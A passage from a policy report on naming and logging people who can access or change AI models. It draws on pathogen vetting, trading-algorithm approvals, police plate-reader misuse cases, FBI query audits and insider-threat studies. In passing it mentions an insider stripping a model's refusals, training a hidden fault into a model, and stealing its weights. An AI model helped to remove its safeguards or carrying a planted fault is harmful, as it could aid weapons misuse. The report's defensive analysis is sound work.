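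First, a registered laboratory identifies someone with a legitimate need for access. Its "responsible official" enters the person in a federal system, which issues a personal number that the scientist keeps even after changing employers. The scientist then sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI, which checks its records. The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the scheme, explains these steps in its *FAQ*. Officials at the health or agriculture department make the final decision, and an approval lasts at most three years.

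Findings that automatically rule a person out include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and commitment to a mental institution. The government must also refuse nationals of countries it lists as supporters of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. Other foreigners go through the same individual check as Americans. This is more selective than the June order that barred every foreign national from Anthropic's newest models. Officials may also refuse someone if a federal agency reasonably suspects them of terrorism or of working for a foreign power, or if public health and safety require it.

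A records check only finds people with a record, so it would miss a careful scientist who became dangerous last month, although the government can revoke an approval at any time if it learns something new. Some laboratories also have to run their own suitability assessments. The laboratory must also make sure that each person has the right training or experience, which the FBI can't judge.

Under the rule, a person has access if they possess a select agent or could gain possession of one, even if they never do. A cleaner alone in a room with an unlocked freezer that holds one needs approval. The laboratory can avoid this by moving the pathogen, adding another lock or alarm, or having an approved person escort the cleaner throughout. Entry logs record names, dates and times. For visitors, they also record the escort and the purpose of the visit. In an emergency, first responders may enter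 without an escort, and the laboratory accounts for its pathogens as soon as practical afterwards.

If a laboratory ends someone's access, it must notify the government immediately and give the reasons. It must also take back keys or change locks. A scientist who loses approval has 180 days to appeal, but stays barred in the meantime. Federal criminal law also punishes people who possess these agents without authority.

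American nuclear medicine has a similar but lighter rule. A hospital's licence to use radioactive material in patients typically names the "authorised users", the physicians who may do so, and the nuclear regulator or a state agency checks their training. Some large institutions have broader licences that let their radiation safety committees approve physicians. Other staff can work under a named physician's supervision. A similar arrangement would be sensible for the institute's fine-tuning team, where one approved engineer might supervise two trainees, provided that the log still identified each of them separately.

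### Approval of a change to a trading algorithm

A trading algorithm can lose a great deal of money, or disrupt a market, before a human notices. Britain therefore requires someone designated by the firm's senior management to authorise each deployment or substantial update. The rule is Article 5(2) of RTS 6, a technical standard that Britain kept from EU law and whose text appears in *Resilience of Trading Systems*. For every material change to the software, the firm must also be able to tell when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

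Of all these rules, RTS 6 comes closest to covering fine-tuning. If the institute kept the same record, it would know which engineer had removed the model's refusals over the weekend and whether anyone had approved the change. RTS 6 doesn't require a reason for each change, but it does require limits to be set before release, such as limits on the number of orders and the markets they can reach, so the approver doesn't rely only on the quality of the code.

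People who approve algorithms also need a yearly certificate under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, as the FCA's *The Certification Regime* sets out. The British government plans to take this certification requirement out of statute. The duty to designate an approver is a separate rule in RTS 6.

The FCA's guidance on its rule SYSC 27.8.23R, as it stood in April 2026, also covers who counts as the approver when several people sign. If they sign for different aspects of a decision, each of them has approved it. If a junior and a senior person sign for the same aspects, only the senior one counts. But if the firm's procedures don't require the senior person to review the junior's decision in detail, both count. An executive who signs without reviewing the decision therefore still counts as an approver. An institute that wants people to be accountable for what they sign could copy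 this guidance almost word for word.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Whom it names | For which action | Who approves the person | Who sees the name | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers | Supervising high-risk AI | The deployer | No duty to publish it | Fine on the deployer |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Two people who check a match | Confirming a biometric identification | The deployer | Whoever holds the log | Fine on the organisation at fault |
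| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Managers and supervisors | Running high-impact AI | The business | The public | Corrective order, then a fine for ignoring it |
| California's SB 524 | The AI user and the signing officer | Writing a police report | Nobody | Readers see the signature; the agency holds the audit trail | No penalty in the section |
| US select agent rules | Everyone with access | Possessing a pathogen, or being able to | The federal government | The laboratory and the government | Loss of access, possible prosecution |
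| US nuclear medicine licences | Physicians | Using radioactive material in patients | The regulator or a hospital committee | The hospital and the regulator | Penalties against the licence holder |
| UK trading rules | The approver and the author of each change | Releasing or changing an algorithm | Senior management | The firm, in its records | Action by the regulator |

Governments vet individuals when one person could do irreversible harm with a small amount of material. Otherwise they mostly let the organisation choose the person. No AI rule in the table requires the government to approve individuals before they may use a model.

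### What the rules cost and achieve

It is too early to know what the AI rules achieve, because the EU's high-risk duties haven't started, Korea is still in its grace period, and California's SB 524 took effect only in January 2026. The audit trail that SB 524 requires probably costs little. According to a statement quoted in the analysis for the California Legislature, Draft One, a widely known report-writing program, could already produce everything the bill required once an agency changed its settings. The statement was made in support of the bill, but it is plausible because a program with individual logins can already identify its users. It also referred to the earlier version of the bill, which required more.

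The rules on select agents have a longer record. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after Congress tightened the law, using research on a bacterium outside the scheme as a control. The number of papers and researchers grew after 2002, but scientists left the field faster than they left the control field, and each million dollars of research money produced between a half and a fifth as many papers as before.

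This is a large loss, but vetting individuals can't account for all of it. The same laws also required inspections, inventories and expensive physical security. Funding surged after the anthrax letters of 2001, so some of the money presumably went on new laboratories or weaker projects. The study is therefore better evidence of the cost of the whole security regime than of the cost of keeping a list of names. It also can't show how many thefts or attacks the rules prevented.

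Vetting also causes delays. A form sent to the wrong agency goes back to the laboratory, and a name spelled differently on two forms can hold up the check. A foreign scientist must already be in the United States on a valid visa before the assessment can begin, which makes a two-week visit hard to arrange. Officials can speed up a check for good cause, such as a short visit by a prominent researcher, but lesser-known researchers are unlikely to benefit from this.

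### A freezer and a login

The select agent rules depend heavily on physical barriers. A pathogen is kept in a freezer inside a room, and an escort can physically stop a visitor from opening the door. A model, however, can be reached from anywhere its network allows. Someone who steals an engineer's password can use it from another country, and the entry log will show the engineer's name. Guards and colleagues help enforce a laboratory's list of approved people because they can recognise them, but a list for a model can be no more reliable than the software that checks who is logging in.

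The broad definition of access also works for AI and is worth borrowing. If access means the ability to gain possession, the institute's four system administrators have access to the weights even if they never open the files. So does anyone who can reset an administrator's password. A manager who listed only the people who use the weights would miss all of them.

AI model weights and pathogens can both be stolen without the theft being noticed. Someone who copies the weights leaves the originals in place. A thief can take a tiny sample of a pathogen and grow more of it, and an inventory of vials may not reveal the loss. In both cases, restricting access after the theft is too late. But a thief needs a laboratory and some skill to grow a pathogen, while someone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model at once and send it to a thousand other people.

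A laboratory might have a few dozen people with access to a dangerous pathogen, but the institute has 600 scientists who want to ask its model questions, mostly harmless ones. If they all needed three-year federal approvals, there would be about 200 renewals a year. A model can also refuse harmful requests while answering legitimate ones, a safeguard that a pathogen lacks. Both points favour leaving ordinary users on role-based access.

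The trading rules fit AI better in some ways, since they cover software that people change often. But their boundary is deployment, and the FCA doesn't consider an algorithm deployed while it is still in development, because it can't yet place orders. That is reasonable for trading, where the danger comes from the orders. An AI model, though, can give a colleague instructions for a weapon while it is still in development, so an institution that waited for deployment before requiring a named person would start too late.

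## What have audits of police surveillance systems found?

Licence-plate readers are a good test of what naming people achieves, because police officers search the data through individual logins, the software records every search, and outsiders have read some of the records.

### How a plate search works

A plate reader is a camera, on a pole or a police car, with software that records the plate number of each passing vehicle, along with the time and place. The software alerts officers when a plate is on a "hot list", such as a list of stolen cars, but it keeps all the other plates too. The California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) reports that 99.9% of the 320 million images held by Los Angeles police showed vehicles that were not on a hot list at the time. An officer can find out where one of those vehicles has been by typing in its plate number.

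Flock Safety is the most prominent American seller of these systems. It has more than 120,000 cameras, which use AI to read plates, and about 140,000 active users. According to an August 2026 Washington Post investigation of the company, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, the leaders of each police agency decide who gets a login, and officers don't need a warrant to search. Each search leaves an entry in an audit log. According to Flock Safety's *Flock's Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia* (2026), an entry includes who searched, when, what they searched for, and the associated case "when applicable". Flock also tells officers in its training guides to give a reason.

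These systems provide better evidence about attribution than about named authorisation, because many agencies log users by name but do little to select who gets an account. The California State Auditor examined four agencies and found that none required a supervisor to approve a new account. Los Angeles put the software on every computer it assigned to staff, whatever their job, and 13,000 people had access.

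There is good evidence that a log helps to prove misuse once somebody suspects it. Defenders of the logs tend not to separate this claim from two others, that a log helps to find misuse nobody suspected and that officers behave better because they know about the log. Whether those are true depends heavily on what the agency does with the log.

### The cases on record

The largest public collection of incidents involving automated licence-plate readers (ALPRs) is the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). The institute is a civil liberties law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras. The database's introduction, dated August, mentions well over 100 incidents, and the list had reached 197 once it included cases from September. The total includes misconduct by individual officers, but also wrongful stops, such as one in Wisconsin where officers drew guns on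 an innocent driver after a false alert, and cases where an agency shared its data too widely.

The Post, counting more narrowly, found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes, 46 of them on Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Within about a week of publication, the Post confirmed more than a dozen further cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). Many of these cases have not reached a verdict.

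### Proving misuse

A woman near Atlanta discovered that her ex-boyfriend, a small-town police chief, had looked up her license plate and her teenage daughter's on Flock about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. She had not understood how he always knew where she had been. He eventually told her that he had looked up her car, but only once, and she believed him. Months later, she found the searches on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released through public records.

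*Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, which Van Pelt wrote for the same website, counted 2,707 searches by the chief in the log, covering only 42 different plates. He searched for one of those plates 411 times. State agents arrested him in November 2025 on charges of stalking, harassment and plate-reader misuse. He died before a trial, so no court ruled on the charges.

Before the arrest, a judge had refused the woman a restraining order because she could not prove that the tracking was continuing. Logs are useful as evidence only to people who can obtain them, and any proof would have been in a log that belonged to the department her ex-boyfriend ran.

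A log also records whose login was used for a search, but the officer supplies the reason, and in two cases that reason was disputed. A sheriff in Idaho used a plate-reader system to search for his wife's car hundreds of times and said he was checking the system's reliability. The state's attorney general concluded that his office could not prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and added that Idaho has no separate offence of misusing a plate reader. In Wisconsin, an officer allegedly labelled searches for his then girlfriend as "welfare" checks. He is charged with misconduct in office and has pleaded not guilty.

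The person named in the log may also have been acting for someone else. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten unauthorised searches for a co-worker who had no access to the system, according to the Institute for Justice. Any list of operators has this weakness. An engineer who isn't approved to fine-tune the research institute's model can ask an approved friend to do it, and the log will contain only the friend's name.

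### Who noticed

The table lists some of the better-documented cases. Most details come from the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* and the news reports discussed here. Cases with no conviction listed in the outcome are still allegations.

| Place | Allegation | Who found it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albany, Georgia | Five officers made searches unrelated to police work | Software flagged them and the department audited the searches | Dismissal and arrest of all five |
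| Savannah, Georgia | Six employees searched for friends and family, or let an outside officer use the system | Software, then an internal investigation | Dismissal of all six, charges against at least four |
| Bibb County, Georgia | Three former deputies tracked people they had relationships with | Software, according to the sheriff | Charges of stalking and other crimes |
| Little Rock, Arkansas | An officer searched for an ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in ten days | An audit | Dismissal |
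| Small town near Atlanta | A chief searched for an ex-girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times | The ex-girlfriend | Charges, then death before trial |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | An officer tracked a partner and the partner's ex nearly 180 times in two months | The people he tracked, using a public website | Resignation |
| Georgetown, Indiana | An officer looked up his wife and a male acquaintance of hers | A Washington Post reporter reading public logs | Arrest and charges |
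| Indian River County, Florida | A sergeant looked up a partner hundreds of times | A reporter reading public logs | Charges |

The institute found that only a few of the dozens of stalking cases it had analysed began with an internal investigation. Most came to light because a victim went to the police, usually as part of a wider complaint about stalking. By contrast, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes a series of dismissals, suspensions and arrests in Georgia in the summer of 2026, many of which followed audits. In DeKalb County, for example, an audit led the police to suspend eight employees, none of whom had lost their job or faced charges when Croft wrote.

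How soon someone reads the log makes a large difference to the victim. The Little Rock officer ran 28 searches. According to the Institute for Justice, a Texas officer indicted on 100 felony counts allegedly ran over 10,000 searches on an ex-girlfriend and her acquaintances. It seems unlikely that anyone was reading that log carefully.

Journalists and victims could do this work only because some agencies had released logs detailed enough to identify who was searching for whom. Flock has since removed officers' names and plate numbers from the logs it shares across its network.

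### Logs that nobody read

The California State Auditor had found the same neglect six years earlier. It examined the police in Fresno and Los Angeles and the sheriffs' offices in Marin and Sacramento, and surveyed 391 police and sheriff's departments across the state. None of the four agencies it examined had ever audited its staff's searches, although state law had required agencies to audit their plate-reader systems since 2016.

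The agencies' explanations were mundane, and they show the problem of many hands again on a small scale. Officials in Fresno and Marin did not know about the legal requirement until the state's auditors arrived. In Sacramento, the previous administrator hadn't told the next one about it. Administrators in Los Angeles could not easily read their log because they had to ask a contractor's software engineer to write a query first. Fresno had an audit policy, but the administrator thought another division was responsible for carrying it out.

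The auditor also checked the reasons users gave for searches over six months. In Sacramento, which required neither a case number nor a reason, users left both blank in 66% of searches. Los Angeles required a case number, but some users typed "investigation" instead. More recent logs also contain entries that a reviewer cannot check against anything. In Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that the three most common reasons, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la".

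The auditor searched the four agencies' internal affairs records back to January 2016 and found no cases of plate-reader misuse. It did not take this as proof that no misuse had occurred, because nobody had been looking for it. An AI laboratory that reports no misuse of its helpful-only models should likewise be asked how it looked.

Marin left a former employee's account open for two months, until the state's auditors pointed it out. Former employees may misuse such access. Georgia investigators have charged a man who allegedly used a sheriff's Flock system more than 60 times in three weeks after he had stopped working there.

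Audits can take a long time to start, even after an official reprimand. The California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 14 Responses* records that Fresno completed its first audit in June 2021, which was more than five years after the law took effect.

### Software that reads the log

In April 2026 Flock launched Audit Assistance, an optional tool that scans officers' searches and alerts a supervisor to unusual patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of activity in the middle of the night. *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* (Kantra, 2026) gives another example, an officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers. Flock keeps the full criteria secret so that officers can't learn to avoid them. That is reasonable, but it also stops outsiders from judging whether the criteria are any good.

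On August 13, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026) that every police customer must use the Audit Assistance tool by the end of 2026. About a third had already switched it on. By the same deadline, officers must enter a case code for every search. They can skip the code in an emergency, but the software will flag each such search for an administrator to review. Flock will also introduce automatic lockouts, which suspend an officer's access after abnormal activity until an administrator has reviewed it.

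The emergency rule is sensible because it lets an officer looking for a kidnapped child search at once and explain afterwards. The lockout goes further than the other measures because it limits the damage before a busy supervisor reads an alert. It will also sometimes lock out a detective who has good reasons for searching for one car all night.

The American Civil Liberties Union objected that no independent evaluator had tested the tool. Its *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) argued that recent arrests don't show whether the tool catches 95% of violators or 5%. It also pointed out that officers had got round an earlier filter, meant to block searches for forbidden purposes, by entering "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason. When Flock replaced the text box with a menu of reasons, officers could see which answers were acceptable.

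The complaint about testing is right, and Flock could easily answer it by planting fake stalking patterns in a set of real logs and letting an outsider count how many the tool finds. The complaint about reasons is weaker when applied to case codes, because a reviewer can look up a case number and check whether the plate is connected to it, which is impossible with "inv". Another ACLU analyst, Jay Stanley, had told the Post that requiring case numbers would make lying harder in a department "well-managed enough to care". Still, an officer could enter the number of a real but unrelated case, and Los Angeles shows that people enter useless information when the software accepts anything.

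The Institute for Justice would go further and require a warrant. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) quotes Robert Frommer, one of the institute's lawyers, calling the changes "window dressing" because police officers would still decide whom to search for. In effect, a warrant rule would require approval from a second person who doesn't work for the police. It would stop most of the stalking in the table, since few officers would ask a judge for permission to follow an ex-wife. A former police commander told the Post that the delay could hold up the response to an active threat. An emergency exception could deal with much of that problem, but the number of searches is harder to deal with. Atlanta's police alone run several hundred a day, so a warrant rule would have to eliminate most searches to be workable, which the institute might accept.

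None of this does much about a corrupt reviewer. In some towns, the administrator who receives the alerts is the police chief. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the chief and deputy chief resigned over allegations that they had used the cameras to track the chief's ex-wife and that the chief had told other officers to track her too. Prosecutors in Milwaukee charged an internal affairs detective with misconduct over the detective's own use of Flock. The detective had been investigating a colleague's misuse of the system. Langley told the Post he hoped mayors and city managers would press for regular audits or outside supervision. A stronger rule would automatically send any alert about an administrator to someone outside the department.

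### When the officer isn't the problem

Some of the largest failures involved no rogue user. In early 2026, police in Mountain View, California, discovered that a "statewide lookup" setting had been on for 29 of their 30 Flock cameras since installation. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a civilian oversight body in another Californian city, reports that this allowed more than 250 agencies to run about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. The board says Flock had turned the setting on without notice. The police chief shut down all the cameras, and the city council voted to end the contract.

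The officers who ran those searches may have had good reasons and proper logins. A review of each officer's conduct could have found nothing wrong with any of the 600,000 searches. The log would have helped only if someone in Mountain View had asked why so many outsiders appeared in it. For the research institute, the equivalent mistake would be an engineer connecting the model to a partner university with the wrong permissions. The person who controls the settings therefore belongs on the list of operators, even if they never query the model.

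Authorised users can also be poorly prepared. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied seven law enforcement agencies that used facial recognition services to identify suspects from photographs. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) found that all seven had started using the services without requiring any training in the technology. Staff at the six agencies with usable data ran about 60,000 searches before a training requirement existed. Only two agencies required training by April 2023.

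GAO's figures don't show that any of the 60,000 searches led police to the wrong person. But an officer who trusts a poor match because nobody explained how the software can fail is in much the same position as the clinician in the moral crumple zone.

### How common is misuse?

The Post's 46 Flock cases include only officers who were caught and whose cases became public, so they don't show how common misuse is. Flock's defenders argue that it is very rare. The cases come to about one in 3,000 of the system's 140,000 active users, and one of the company's investors called the number "infinitesimally small". But the true number of users who misused the system would be about 48 if the known cases are 95% of the total, and 920, or about one user in 150, if they are 5%. Nobody knows which percentage is closer. The comparison is also rough because the cases go back several years, while the 140,000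 are current users.

For the same reason, the surge in reported cases in the summer of 2026 doesn't show that misuse was increasing. More agencies had switched on the audit tool, reporters were requesting logs, and victims had heard of a website where they could check their plates. These changes would uncover more cases even if officers were behaving better.

Insiders also disagree about how common misuse is. A Florida officer who lost his job and pleaded no contest to charges including stalking told the Post that "pretty much everybody" in his department used the system improperly. His former chief said that an audit had found only one person out of compliance. The officer had an obvious motive to exaggerate the misuse, as did the chief to minimize it.

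Abusaid (2026), in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*, reports that the city audited 115,578 searches from 2026 and flagged 0.07% of them, or about 79, for further review. The police chief expected the investigation to take up to 60 days, and some of the flagged searches may turn out to be legitimate. Improper searches may also go unflagged. An audit that looks for unusual patterns, for example, will probably miss an officer who looks up a neighbour once, during a shift, and types a plausible reason.

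The figure also counts searches, not people. One Savannah officer allegedly made more than 400 searches for a romantic rival, about five times as many as Atlanta flagged across its entire police department. A department could have a tiny percentage of improper searches and still have several officers stalking people.

A department could better estimate how often its officers search without a good reason by picking a few hundred searches at random and checking each against its case file. The California State Auditor recommended random selection as part of a proper audit. This method would find few stalkers, because most searches are presumably fine. It is also another reason to use case codes, since nobody can match a search marked "la la la la" to a case file.

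### Do logs deter anyone?

The officers in these cases knew, or should have known, that they were using their own logins, and many searched hundreds of times anyway. This shows that logging names doesn't deter every officer. It doesn't prove that logs fail to deter others, because an officer who considered looking up an ex-wife and decided against it won't appear in a database of abuse. The fired Florida officer complained that his department didn't audit searches nearly as much as it should, so perhaps he hadn't expected anyone to read the log. The Idaho sheriff didn't stop even when he knew he was under scrutiny. According to his successor, he kept searching for his wife's car several times a day in the weeks after a prosecutor complained about him to the attorney general's office.

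The best evidence on deterrence comes from the FBI, which changed its rules for one database several times while other officials kept checking its searches. The database holds communications collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a law that lets US agencies target foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. It includes Americans' messages to and from those foreigners. FBI staff may search it for an American's name, phone number or email address only if they are looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and use terms no broader than necessary.

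The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes how, from about 2016, lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division found more and more FBI searches that broke the rules. Many occurred because staff misunderstood the standard. Staff could also search for a long list of people at once with a single justification, so one bad decision produced many violations. In 2018 the court that supervises the programme ruled that the FBI's practices were inconsistent with both the law and the Constitution.

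In 2019 the FBI began to require a written justification for every search about an American. The court had hoped this would make staff think about the standard and help reviewers check their work. Reviewers still found significant violations in 2020 and 2021. Requiring a written justification does little to correct staff who sincerely misunderstand the standard.

The FBI then made several changes at once in 2021 and 2022. It required designated staff to approve certain sensitive searches in advance and improved its training. To prevent accidental searches, it also changed its software so that staff had to opt in before a search included Section 702 data. According to figures the FBI announced through HSToday, its own auditors measured 96% compliance after these reforms, up from 82% before. In 2023 the FBI introduced escalating consequences for staff who repeatedly broke the rules through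 negligence, and began referring reckless or intentional cases to its inspectors.

An April 2024 law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search about an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reported that compliance was 98.6% in the following year and that most violations were administrative errors such as typos. An official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), put the rate at 98.9% in March 2026. By then, anyone involved in a non-compliant search immediately but temporarily lost access to the raw data.

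This is much better evidence than a count of arrests, because the reviewers looked at searches that nobody had complained about. However, the percentages come from different auditors and may not be strictly comparable. The Inspector General relied on the Justice Department's judgement of which searches were lawful. It could study only one year under the new law, and warned that this was too short to conclude the problem was over.

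The order of events suggests that written reasons alone were not enough, and that adding advance approvals, software changes and training helped. The rise from 82% to 96% followed those additions and came before the penalties of 2023, so the penalties can't explain it. The penalties may have contributed to the later, smaller gain, but so may the new law. After the law passed, the FBI initially let only lawyers approve searches about Americans. When the FBI was considering whether to let other supervisors approve some of these searches too, the Inspector General cited the better compliance that had followed the lawyers-only rule.

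Most FBI violations were mistakes, while most of the police cases involve people who allegedly knew they were doing wrong. Training and a second opinion are well suited to preventing mistakes, but an approver who asks what the search is for is more likely to deter an officer who is stalking someone.

Few institutions could copy the whole arrangement. Between 1,500 and 2,500 people at the FBI searched Section 702 data in the year the Inspector General studied, and lawyers could review every search about an American. The research institute could have somebody approve each fine-tuning run in advance, since there may be only a few a week, but it could not do this for every ordinary question.

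The number of searches FBI staff run about Americans has also fallen consistently since 2022, when they ran nearly 120,000. An official report covered in WNYT's *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* attributes much of the fall to tighter rules, including the written justification. That looks like deterrence, but some of the deterred searches may have been useful. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the Inspector General that staff might now be avoiding searches they ought to run, and could miss a serious threat as a result. The Inspector General did not investigate why the number had fallen.

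## Does naming and logging people reduce insider misuse?

The FBI changed several rules at once, so its figures can't show how much of the improvement came from recording who ran each search and why. A few controlled studies provide better evidence, but they concern employees who open records they shouldn't, usually out of curiosity or to do someone a favour. There is much less evidence on thieves and saboteurs.

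### Theft, sabotage, misuse and error

CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sorts insider cases by what the insider did. Its *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (Silowash, Cappelli and colleagues, 2012) lists theft of intellectual property, sabotage of computer systems, fraud, espionage and accidents. At the imaginary research institute, theft would include copying the model's weights, and sabotage would include training a hidden fault into the next version. A scientist who uses the model to read a colleague's files out of curiosity doesn't quite fit the list, so a broader category of misuse is helpful. An engineer who removes the model's refusals by accident falls under error.

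Insiders' motives can be odder than these categories suggest. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) warn managers of nuclear sites not to look only for malice. One man allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear plant to draw attention to its weak security and earn a reward. An AI engineer might disable a filter for a similar reason. Other insiders act because someone has threatened their families.

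Logging people by name can deter only those who consider that they may be identified and who mind being identified. Most casual snoopers probably do mind. But an engineer who believes an action is allowed has no reason to hesitate, and someone whose family is in danger has a stronger reason to go ahead. A spy who expects to be abroad before anyone reads the log may not care about being identified.

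### What employees say they would do

*Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2013) tested whether people are less willing to break access rules when a system makes them feel accountable. The participants were students who read descriptions of an imaginary system. *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2015) tested this more realistically, with staff at a large private university who used its student records system in their work.

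Each employee read a short story about someone breaking the rules. In one, a woman asks a records clerk for her husband's transcript because he is travelling and his applications are due that day, and the clerk hands it over. The employee then saw mock-ups of the records system's login screen. A screen could show the employee's own photo, name and job title. It could also show signs that the system was recording activity, that somebody would evaluate it, or that other users were online. These four elements make 16 combinations, and each employee saw four at random. After each one, the employee rated how likely they would be to do what the person in the story did.

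The researchers invited 1,190 staff, and 318 completed the survey, producing 1,272 ratings. The table gives the average change in willingness to break the rules when each element was present. The staff answered on a scale from 0 to 10, but the students may have used a different scale, so it is safer to compare numbers within a column than between columns.

| Element | Students (2013) | University staff (2015) |
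|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | −0.76 | −0.12 |
| Awareness of logging | −0.85 | −0.23 |
| Expectation of an audit or evaluation | −0.78 | −0.20 |
| Presence of other users | −0.41 | −0.13 |

All of these effects are statistically significant, but those among staff are small. Staff weren't very willing to break the rules in the first place. With none of the elements on the screen, their average willingness was about 1.4 out of 10 by the model's estimate. Seeing their own name and photo reduced that by roughly 9%, and logging reduced it by about 16%. If the four effects simply added up, they would cut it by nearly half.

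In an exploratory analysis, Vance and colleagues found that logging and the expectation of evaluation had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, while identifiability and logging together had a smaller effect than their sum. This fits what happened in the police departments that logged every search by name and never read the log. The analysis was done after the fact, though, so another study should repeat it before anyone relies on it.

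The study also tested the effect of reminding people that they are identifiable, which is slightly different from naming them. It compared a screen that displayed the employee's photo with one that didn't. Replacing a shared account with individual logins is a much bigger change and might have a much bigger effect.

Misunderstanding the rules mattered far more than any of the four elements. In another of the stories, a professor asks an assistant for the ages and grades of students who took part in a research project. Sharing them breaks US privacy law unless the students agree, though the request looks like ordinary work. Employees were more willing to go along with this request than with any other. Their willingness was about 1.2 points higher than for a story about simple curiosity, a difference around ten times the effect of identifiability. These employees needed someone to explain the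 rule, as did the FBI staff who misread their search standard.

It is hard to know how far to trust what people say they would do. The researchers promised anonymity, but someone looking at their own staff photo may still give the respectable answer. They looked for signs of this and found none, though they hadn't included the usual questionnaire for measuring it. Nearly three quarters of the invited staff didn't complete the survey, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. The stakes were also low, so an employee's reluctance to hand over a transcript is weak evidence of how an engineer would respond to a large bribe for a model's weights.

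### A warning on the same night

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial that measured what employees did at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring software flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they weren't treating. The centre emailed 219 of them the night they were flagged, telling them that it had identified them as opening a record with no known work purpose and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no warning.

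Over the rest of the seven months, 4 of the warned employees (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of those not warned (40%). The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the warned group was responding to the email and perhaps to the expectation of punishment.

The write-up has some flaws. The title calls the trial nonrandomized, but according to the text, the centre chose the warned employees at random. The methods section describes a statistical test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, presumably left over from another paper. Nick Culbertson, a co-author, worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. These are reasons for caution, but a gap between 4 people and 90 is too large to depend on the choice of test. Imperfect randomization would have to skew the selection badly to produce a twentyfold difference.

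The trial is better evidence for prompt review than for naming. The hospital could already trace each access to an individual in both groups, yet all 444 people still opened a first record, and 40% of those who received no warning went on to open another or return to the same one. The warned group behaved differently because they learned that somebody had noticed. Still, the hospital could send the email only because it knew whose login was whose, whereas with a shared account it would have had to warn a whole ward.

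Like the police cases, the trial can't show how many people the log deterred from ever snooping.

The trial doesn't justify expecting the same 95% reduction elsewhere. In the unwarned group, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as before, so the email mostly stopped people from going back to one person's record, perhaps that of a relative or colleague. Too few violations involved new patients to tell whether it would stop someone working through the whole database. The trial also counted only what the software flagged, so it would have counted a warned employee as a success if they borrowed a colleague's login or learned to look only when they had a plausible excuse.

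The main problem with using warning emails against the worst kinds of AI misuse is that they arrive after the first offence. A nurse who stops after looking at one record has done limited harm, but an engineer who copies the weights once has no need to do it again, and a warning before the copying finished would only encourage them to hurry. A hospital-style email would suit the institute's 600 scientists, some of whom may try a forbidden question out of curiosity. To protect the weights, the institute needs a control that can stop the copying before it finishes, such as two-person approval or an automatic block.

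All these studies are also old in AI terms. The hospital data come from 2018, before an employee could leave an AI agent working overnight. A warning within hours was quick enough for someone opening one record at a time, but it might be too slow for someone whose agent can open thousands.

### Five culprits among 5,000 staff

The hospital could send its emails only because its software had found the right people. Finding them is difficult when very few employees do anything wrong. Suppose that 5 of an institution's 5,000 staff misuse their access, and that its detector catches 90% of culprits and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. On average, it will raise 4.5 true alarms (90% of 5) and about 50 false ones (1% of 4,995), so only about 8% of its alarms will be right.

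This happens because innocent people outnumber culprits by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the culprits do. The share of people who are guilty to begin with is called the base rate. If *p* is the base rate, the share of this detector's alarms that are right, known as its precision, is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

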